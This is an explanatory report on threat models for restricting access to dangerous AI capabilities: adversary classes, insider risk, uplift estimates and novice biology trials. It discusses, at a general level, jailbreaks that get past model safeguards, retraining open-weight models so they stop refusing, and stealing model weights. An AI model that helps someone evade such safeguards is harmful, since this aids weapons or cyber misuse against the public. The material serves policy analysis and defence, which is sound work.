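# Threat models for restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities and knowledge

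## Why the choice of adversary decides what should be restricted

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, access restriction means limiting who can use an AI system's most dangerous abilities, who can have a copy of the system, and who can learn how to build one. Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineer who fixes them and the criminal who exploits them, and the two may type the same request. Removing the ability would take it away from both, so someone has to decide whom to keep out.

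The tool for that decision is the threat model, which comes from computer security. It is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, how those people could get it, and what harm would follow. The adversary, or threat actor, is the person, group or state that the restriction has to stop. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better AI than attackers get, recommends that a threat model cover how feasible and costly misuse would be in practice, the attackers' goals and abilities, and concrete scenarios. The effort is worthwhile because unequal access costs the developer money and puts excluded users at a disadvantage, which somebody has to justify.

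Developers routinely leave their assumptions about the adversary implicit, or state them inconsistently, when they assess their models before release, according to a review by Zhang (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. This matters because adversaries differ. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, cites lone actors who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, divides attackers into five classes.

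### What there is to restrict

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. RAND counts at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled.

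Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and customers use them without receiving the weights. The developer can monitor requests, tighten filters quickly or close accounts. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the developer gives up all of these controls on release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models come with "no undo button". A licence can forbid harmful uses, but they point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and access for outside software, to the release of weights, data and code together.

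Developers use safeguards to prevent a model from giving users harmful answers. Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights as a tendency to refuse, and others are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their models more robust but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. An attacker hardly needs a jailbreak for an open-weight model, since they can run it without the screening programs and retrain it not to refuse.

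A developer can control who uses a capability separately from who can obtain the model weights that carry it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI developer Anthropic's launch announcement of June 2026, describes one model offered at two levels of access. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. This is an early form of trusted access, in which a restricted capability goes only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

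The classifiers on the public product also affect honest users. Anthropic put the share of sessions with any request diverted to a weaker model below 5%, but at launch the diverted requests included most of those on biology and chemistry. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes a head of product at the company, who called the settings "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. A thief who copied the weights from the servers would have the model behind both products without the classifiers.

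An adversary can also steal algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare this with stealing weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while stolen insights give the capacity to build successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. A rival who obtained it before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it trained from then on.

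How useful a training recipe is to a rival depends on the rival's resources. It is little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, so a lone amateur has almost no use for most recipes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make an exception for cheap techniques that a small team could apply to a downloaded model.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accordingly lists controlled access for a limited set of users, security for weights, and security for algorithmic secrets as separate measures. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, define access in more detail, by which component of a model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and which group they belong to. Where spending should go depends on the adversary, because an amateur uses the chat interface, while a foreign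 intelligence service may try to steal the weights or target the people who know how to produce them.

### Partial exclusion and total secrecy

Suppose a hundred people would each cause one incident by misusing some capability, and an access control stops each of them with 99% probability. The expected number of incidents falls from a hundred to one, which is an excellent result for fraud or everyday hacking. Such a control is a broad-access restriction, meant to keep a capability from most people while tolerating some leakage.

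Anthropic holds Fable 5 to this standard. The company thinks universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request, are probably impossible to rule out. It aims to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. An outside bug bounty found none in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, but safeguards can still be good despite such a result.

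The hundredfold cut is probably a slight overestimate. The people who get past an access restriction are likely to be skilled and persistent, and would have done more damage than average, so stopping 99% of would-be misusers may prevent less than 99% of the harm.

Now let the hundred attempts come from one intelligence service that wants a secret, each with a 1% chance of success. A single attempt fails with probability 0.99. All hundred fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 0.37, and the rest is the chance of at least one success:

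1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%

If an intelligence service makes a hundred attempts to steal a secret, and each has a 1% chance of success, the service will more likely than not get it. Once one attempt succeeds, stopping the others achieves very little, because the service already has a copy. To keep the overall risk across those hundred attempts to 1%, the defender would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about one in ten thousand. State-grade protection, meaning security that can stop a well-funded intelligence service that has chosen this target, is therefore a different undertaking from a good public gate.

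The arithmetic is the same in both cases, though. The public gate also has a 63% chance of letting at least one person through, but the cases differ in whether one person getting through matters. If a single amateur could start a pandemic, one expected incident would be a failure, and the gate would have to meet something close to the standard for secrets. A hundredfold reduction would still be well worth having, but it wouldn't be enough.

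Attempts are rarely independent, though all of this assumes they are. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, contrasts burglaries, which hit individual houses, with floods, which reach everyone in the neighbourhood or no one. Computer failures tend to resemble floods. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time at every door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can open all the doors and pass the method to people with no skill.

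In the extreme case, all hundred attempts depend on the same hidden flaw, and there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists. The chance of at least one success is then 1% instead of 63%, which is better for someone keeping a secret. The operator of a public gate should be more worried, because the expected number of incidents is still one, but there is now a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a hundred. A jailbreak posted online is a flaw of this type. Once it is out, the share of people the gate kept away last month is a poor guide to this month, and how fast the developer finds and fixes the flaw matters more.

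Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk from states, because an intelligence service learns from a failed attempt and chooses its next route accordingly. Schneier points out that attackers, unlike floods, adapt to defences, and Zhang notes that attackers need only one success while defenders must cover every route. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts if they notice them. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how small chances add up and is not a forecast of any actual theft.

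A gate that is 99% effective at one company is not 99% effective worldwide, because a terrorist whom one model refuses can try another. The tests behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* found some safeguards well hardened and others that could be broken quickly and cheaply. Terrorists can also turn to open-weight models, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

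### Two opposite errors

A developer worried about amateurs can spend heavily on the wrong protections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe several levels of protection for research know-how. The lowest levels are ordinary good practice and cost little. The top levels involve isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be out of reach without a government's help, and they expect it to change how the whole organisation works. None of the expensive measures stops a person who types a request into the public chat window, because that person doesn't need to break in.

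Excessive caution also does harm outside the company. Kembery and colleagues warn that restricting access too tightly prevents useful applications from being built and delays safety research, much of which requires more access to a model than the public has. Tight restrictions can also concentrate power over the technology in a few hands.

The opposite error is to rely on access controls for a public service when the adversary is a state. Those controls only restrict people who use the service. A state that steals the weights can run the model without monitoring, and RAND observed in 2024 that discussions of commercial companies often left high-priority state operations out of the threat model. A state's developers can also train their own model on a restricted model's answers, a method called distillation, which Fable 5 has a classifier to counter. Or they can download an open-weight model.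 NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 US government report, warned that widely available weights could let rival states get around American export controls on advanced chips.

People who work on biological weapons disagree about which adversaries deserve the most attention. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complain that the field has fixed on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, almauroni quotes this passage while arguing that concern about home-made pandemics crowds out more obvious threats. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced people and groups. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because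 the technology was out of reach. If that is right, the priorities are to screen orders for synthetic DNA, strengthen the safeguards on AI models and fund more intelligence and disruption work, though these measures would do little about a state with its own laboratories.

*Who Should We Fear More* uses a simple model to suggest that each side could be right at a different time. The model treats an attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor must complete, and assumes that powerful actors are rare and weak ones common. In an invented example, one strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step, and a hundred weak actors each have a 50% chance. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35% of the time, while the weak actors together can expect about 0.1 successes. Over two steps, the strong actor succeeds 81% of the time, and the weak actors can expect 25 successes.

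When an attack requires many steps, a powerful actor is more likely to be responsible, but as the number of steps falls, amateurs as a group quickly become the more likely source. The point at which this change happens depends on assumptions about how power and success are distributed, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. AI that removes steps provides uplift (the increase in an adversary's chance of success from having the capability), moves the danger towards amateurs, and strengthens the case for restricting public access.

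The decision therefore starts with describing the adversary, then estimating what they would gain and how long anyone could deny it to them. The next steps are to choose the controls (on public use, weights, research methods and scientific knowledge), choose the legal instrument that imposes them, and compare the drawbacks.

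## Describing the adversary

A good description of an adversary lets two people, working separately, agree on who fits it. "A well-resourced group" is too vague, since a police force and an intelligence service would interpret it very differently. "Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million" is much clearer. This description may still be wrong, but people can check it. An evaluator can give a test team the same time and money, and a critic who knows of a group that had more can object.

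### Five classes of attack

In 2024, RAND sorted attacks aimed at stealing model weights into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to describe the people who might attempt them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes for the theft of research methods.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
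| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
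| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The boundaries between classes are points on a continuum, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes categorize operations, although their titles mostly name kinds of people, and RAND tells readers to follow the definition where the two conflict. An attack by a capable hacker group counts as OC2 if it is random or the group has little interest in the target. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. An adversary profile that names a state is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how much that state wants the particular target.

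The budgets for the upper classes look small because they cover only the specific operation. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which might not cover their salaries, but an intelligence service has already paid for most of what makes it dangerous. RAND similarly warns against pricing an attack by what its tools would cost a newcomer, because states build such tools once and use them many times.

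RAND matches each class of attacker with a level of protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the level for OC2 attackers requires a system that can "likely" thwart them, but gives no probability for "likely". A defence that stops 70% of attempts and one that stops 99% could both meet that requirement.

### Insiders

RAND puts criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, in the same class, OC3, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The insider may have far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate of ten professionals, but starts with access that the syndicate would spend months trying to get. The measures needed against each overlap only in part, so RAND's recommended protection for this class combines everything needed against both. An outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop looks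 much like that employee, so a rule that stops any one employee from copying the weights obstructs both of them.

This grouping is more useful for setting a security budget than for profiling an adversary. A syndicate is best described by its tools and funds, and an insider by their role, the access it gives them, and why they might betray their employer. A threat model that names OC3 as the adversary therefore probably needs separate descriptions of the syndicate and the insider. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many attack methods but broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk, and those Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even an OC1 attacker could exploit a former employee.

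People who aren't employees can also have an insider's access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate them, used models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic reported that many vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", apparently the less capable of its classes of chemical and biological adversary. Because Anthropic had a named class to check the vetting against, it could report a specific failure instead of a general worry about contractors.

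### Six attributes for misuse

RAND ranks attackers by skills useful for theft, which are information security and, in the upper classes, intelligence gathering and physical operations. These skills are a poor guide to who could misuse biological information from a model. A microbiologist who has never broken into a computer would rank at or below OC1, along with people who couldn't do anything dangerous in a laboratory.

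Zhang draws on research into terrorism, biosecurity and hacking to propose a profile with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. One of his two worked examples is a radicalised person with graduate training in microbiology who acts alone and has access to a shared university laboratory.

| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest and highest tier | The graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
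| Technical sophistication | Skill in using, hosting and altering AI models | Types prompts; redefines what is possible | 2 of 5: runs own copy of a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise the actor has without AI | None; intuitive mastery | 3 of 5: some specific expertise, can plan an approach |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group | One person or a tiny cluster; an institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5: alone |
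| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already to hand | Publicly available; large and sustained | 2 of 4: restricted or institutional access |
| Financial capacity | Money to buy what is missing | Under $1,000; over $10 million | 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Duration, including preparation | Under a day; over six months | 4 of 5: one to six months |

This person ranks very low on money, headcount and hacking skill. The danger comes from their knowledge, laboratory and patience, which a single scale of capability hides. Someone with this training has little use for a model as a textbook but might benefit from its help with planning, so Zhang would test long planning tasks, with participants at doctoral level instead of second-year undergraduates.

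His other example is a criminal group of five who want quick money. They have better AI skills and more funds, but they know little about their targets and spend less than a week on the job. Their gaps in knowledge matter most, so a test should measure whether the model fills them. An evaluator who described both cases only as "moderately capable" would have no reason to test them differently.

The microbiologist's profile seems to contain a mistake. It assigns the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run models themselves, to someone with minimal experience of AI beyond consumer chat services. This matters because a person who runs a downloaded model bypasses the developer's filters. The mismatch is fairly easy to spot because each attribute has its own line, but few readers would have noticed it in a paragraph.

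The knowledge tiers are also disputed. Zhang bases them partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from a text. Some historians of weapons programmes regard the need for this skill as a major barrier. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely on this barrier too much. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. This case shows that a lone attacker can sometimes get past the barrier, though not how often, and making explosives requires different skills from biological work. It is still a good reason to test people one tier below the expected adversary before assuming that they would fail.

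### What developers' policies name

Zhang also collected every description of an adversary in the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Magic, a company that builds coding models, gives the most specific description. It describes a cyberattacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Amazon also describes its "moderately skilled" cyberattacker as having an undergraduate's understanding of the field, and Microsoft defines an expert on weapons as someone with a relevant doctorate.

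Most of the other descriptions are labels. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and "well-resourced state actors", and Meta to "a group with extensive resources", but neither gives figures for the resources. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but elsewhere refers only to "terrorists" and "professional hackers". G42, an Emirati company, has one fairly clear description, a person with only introductory biology experience, and one very broad one, "a determined actor". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no adversary for weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic describes several for weapons but none for cyberattacks. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, are among the companies that have published almost nothing about adversaries, although they have the most need to consider a model's users before release because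 they cannot withdraw it afterwards.

Labels also make it hard to tell when a policy has changed. In 2025, the upper weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The April 2026 version that Zhang quotes has "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Dropping "state" may have extended the threshold to private groups, or may have been a matter of style. Neither phrase contains a number, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would now act sooner.

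In the policy that METR quotes, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds leave room for differences between models and for a science that is still young. That is a fair argument for capability thresholds, since nobody yet knows how to measure capabilities well. It is weaker for descriptions of adversaries, because a developer can specify an adversary's budget and time in weeks today and revise them next year.

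### How a vague profile spoils a test

Suppose a model completes some harmful task in 2% of attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, then:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%

pass@100 = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The same model looks mostly harmless with five attempts and dangerous with a hundred. Zhang asks which number better reflects the time and money an adversary has, and a policy that describes the adversary only as "well-resourced" is too vague to settle this. Two laboratories could test equally capable models with different numbers of attempts (k) and publish opposite conclusions in good faith.

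The right number of attempts also depends on how much time and money a failure uses up and whether the adversary notices it. A hacker often learns within seconds that an attempt has failed and can try again at almost no expense. In a laboratory, a failure may use up weeks, and a beginner may not recognise bad advice. For the graduate researcher, a realistic test would allow months of questions to the model but only a few physical attempts, and a single value of k cannot represent both limits.

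A test run on a small computing budget can also understate what a better-funded attacker would achieve. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which larger budgets went with higher success on cyber tasks. A test can be misleading if it counts a whole task as a failure because the model failed at a step the adversary could do unaided. Zhang suggests supplying the results of such steps at the start. He also recommends giving participants time to get used to the test environment, because a real adversary with months to spend would work faster than a newcomer.

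### Who would want to

Zhang's six attributes measure what an adversary could do, not what it wants. RAND considers willingness only narrowly. When its experts scored whether a class of attacker could carry out a method, they considered whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, but assumed the attacker wanted to steal the weights. Neither framework estimates how many people want to cause a given harm, and for mass killing that number seems very small.

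Past spending on attacks gives some support for this. Zhang cites a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, almost all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, and Zhang found few other operations on that scale. Hardly any group is known to have made a sustained investment in mass casualties, although cheap plots can also kill many people and some expensive ones may have left no public record.

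The risk depends on how many people have both the wish and the ability to kill on a large scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million has the wish and 10,000 people know how. If the wish and the knowledge are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI makes the knowledge accessible to ten million people, the expected number rises to ten, even though nobody's intentions have changed. In practice, the wish and the knowledge are probably related to some degree. Long professional training may deter or expose some dangerous people, and if so, a shortcut around it removes a filter as well as a delay. However, a committed person may complete the training anyway.

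A state's intent is usually less certain than its capability. A large state may have been able to do great harm for decades, but it is unclear whether it would, against whom, and what would deter it. It may also want a capability for espionage or deterrence and never use it to kill.

An adversary profile should record what outcome the adversary would count as success and what would make them give up. Criminals after money will often move to an easier target when one becomes harder to attack, so a partial obstacle works well against them. The same obstacle may only delay an ideologically committed person with six months to spare.

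Intent is much harder to observe than money or time. *Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The American radio station WDBO reports that the people behind the cases ranged from spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals to state-sponsored propaganda groups. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five cases in biology, all involving researchers whose work could have aided weapons development. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, told The New York Times that these were examples of state-sponsored weapons developers.

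If Weber is right, the clearest real cases so far resemble the state programmes in the policies more than the novices. These are only the cases that one company happened to detect and chose to publish, so they can't show how common each type of adversary is. KEYT reported Anthropic's warning that beneficial uses of biology give bad actors "a kind of 'plausible deniability'", so when a request does not reveal its purpose, a developer has to look at who is asking.

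### Precision about people who have not acted

These tiers and dollar figures can make guesswork about people who have not yet acted look like measurement. Zhang's time tiers for physical attacks come from an American dataset of 1,360 terrorism cases, of which only 272 had usable dates. His figures for hackers instead measure the time between a break-in and its discovery, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. He uses both as rough proxies and calls his top financial tier preliminary. The scale is least certain for the strongest attackers, where the stakes are highest. RAND's experts agreed much less about the two strongest classes of attacker than about the other three, and many of those with a national security background said that the public never hears of most major state attacks.

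AI is also changing what a given number of people can do. An earlier RAND study found no statistically significant benefit when people used AI for offensive cyber tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that by April 2026 AI agents had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a year of real misuse at Anthropic and question whether technical sophistication or the range of techniques someone uses is still a good measure of the risk they pose. RAND's definitions can still work because they compare operations. If one person with a set of agents can do what ten professionals could do in months, that person's attack belongs in OC3. But developers who assume a lone attacker is OC1 will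 be wrong more and more often.

The objection is strongest against treating a profile as a forecast. Zhang intends a more modest use, comparing profiles to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial to fix their assumptions before anyone knows the results. Where the evidence does not justify a single tier, a profile can give a range, such as any time horizon up to a month. Without a profile, testers still have to guess at a suitable number of attempts, budget and choice of participants, but they do not have to defend those guesses.

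A simple safeguard is to raise the adversary's least certain attribute by one tier and see whether the decision changes. If a developer would release a model when the adversary has $50,000 but not when the adversary has $1 million, the developer should refine its estimate of the adversary's budget before release. If the decision stays the same, the exact figure hardly matters.

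## Estimating what the adversary would gain

Uplift is the difference between what an adversary could do with the AI capability and what they could do with the resources they would have had anyway, such as search engines, textbooks, colleagues and weaker models. A model can explain a dangerous procedure perfectly and still give no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation in a library. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) expresses uplift as the risk with an AI assistant on the market minus the risk without it.

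### A formula for broad access

When many people can use a capability, the expected number of extra incidents in a year is:

extra incidents = people with access × share who would attempt harm × (chance of success with the capability − chance without it)

Suppose a hundred million people can use a model, and one in ten million of them would attempt some serious harm in a given year. Suppose also that the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%. There would be ten attempts a year, each two percentage points more likely to succeed. On average, the model would therefore add 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years.

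Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the answer, so the input with the widest range of plausible values affects the answer most. The ranges below are also invented, but their relative widths are realistic.

| Input | Central guess | Plausible range | Extra incidents a year across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100 million | 50 to 200 million | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Share who would attempt harm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion to 1 in a million | 0.002 to 2 |
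| Gain in chance of success | 2 points | 0.5 to 6 points | 0.05 to 0.6 |

A developer can count its users, and experiments can roughly measure the gain in success. No experiment can measure how many people would attempt mass harm, so that number, in the middle row, is the least known, and it is also the most important.

The formula is still useful for comparing options. If a filter halves the gain in success for the same group of users, it halves the extra incidents, whatever the share of attackers. The unknown share matters much more when a developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it doesn't cancel out of that calculation.

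The formula also assumes that the capability leaves the number of attempts unchanged, which is doubtful. A tool that makes an attack look easy may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the model in the example also raised the number of attempts from ten to twenty a year, the expected incidents per year would be 0.1 without it (10 × 1%) and 0.6 with it (20 × 3%), a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.2.

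Clymer and colleagues use what they call a toy model, which also holds the number of attempts fixed but adds the time an attacker spends. In it, a novice's chance of success rises with the time spent, and safeguards reduce uplift because getting around them takes time. If an AI model would save a novice ten weeks of work but tricking it into answering would take twelve, the novice would be better off without it.

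*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts separately for AI's effects on the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then adds up the results over different kinds of attack. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the worldwide harm from cybercrime. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

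Both figures are estimates. They scale with a baseline of $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' guesses, and the calculation assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI. Anterola and colleagues rely only on the coarse result that the figure for public access would exceed $1 billion across the whole range. They considered the evidence on biological weapons too thin to produce a number.

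### Novices answering questions

The best evidence on what novices gain comes from trials that give some people language models and others only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (This is a different Zhang from the one who devised the six-attribute adversary profile.) The team came from Scale AI (a data and evaluation company), SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and two universities.

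Ten participants without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with models and working without them. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with models could consult several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the answers.

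With models, the novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. That is a large gain, but the assisted novices still got most of the answers wrong. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the gain if read as a ratio of accuracy.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices using models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet and 22% for experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and may have been short of time. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%, so the novices often missed answers that a model could give on its own.

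The advantage disappeared on one of the eight sets of tasks, where the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. Novices with models scored 53% on that set, compared with 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models would have helped mainly by finding the paper. The result is less reliable because of an error in the instructions, but it fits the definition of uplift, since someone who already has the right document gains less from a tool that finds it.

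About 90% of the participants with models reported no difficulty with safeguards. Some of them may simply have asked questions that no safeguard covered.

### Novices at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of hands-on work. They put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and set them five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants were not taught laboratory technique and had to work out which materials to use.

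Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

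When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

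Most forecasters had expected models to help participants more than they did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

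### Why a good answer may not help at the bench

Experts write the questions in most biology tests in technical language, whereas a novice in a lab has to work out what to ask and notice if the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Participants who had access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those who didn't, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

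Much of the work is also manual. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show good technique. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study of Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, likewise describes skill, more often than knowledge, as the main barrier for an untrained person.

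A test question also covers only one step of a laboratory project, which succeeds only if every step is completed. If a novice has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project, the chance of completing all ten is about 11%. A model that guarantees success at one step raises this only to about 13%, even though it would answer every test question about that step correctly.

The trial may also differ from a real attempt. It supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. But it limited participants to four hours a day, forbade them to study at home and gave them only one short training session in using models. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded a picture for advice. A determined person with six months might do much better. METR's essay concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the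 real effect.

Both trials used models from around mid-2025, which developers have replaced several times since. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers released four new leading models. METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on models already in use, except for open-weight models.

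Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, and an AI agent can carry out an attack as well as explain it. Anterola and colleagues report tests on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed fewer than two steps on average. Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, completed all 32 in six of ten attempts. A novice who directs such an agent needs much less skill, so results from the biology laboratory are a poor guide to how much AI helps novices hack.

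### Why novices and states gain from different capabilities

A state weapons programme already employs specialists, who may learn nothing new from an explanation that greatly improves a novice's chances. The state could still gain at least as much as the novice. In another invented example, an attack has two steps that depend mainly on information and three that depend on skill and equipment, and a model improves only the information steps.

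| Actor | Chance at each information step | Chance at each practical step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20%, rising to 80% | 10% | 0.004%, rising to 0.064% |
| State programme | 95%, rising to 99% | 80% | 46%, rising to 50% |

The novice's chance of success becomes sixteen times as large, while the state's rises by less than a tenth. But the novice gains only 0.06 percentage points and the state gains four. About 66 such novices, each making an attempt, would add as much expected harm as the one state, assuming that the state wanted to attack and that each success did the same damage. A report of "sixteenfold uplift" is therefore incomplete without the starting chance.

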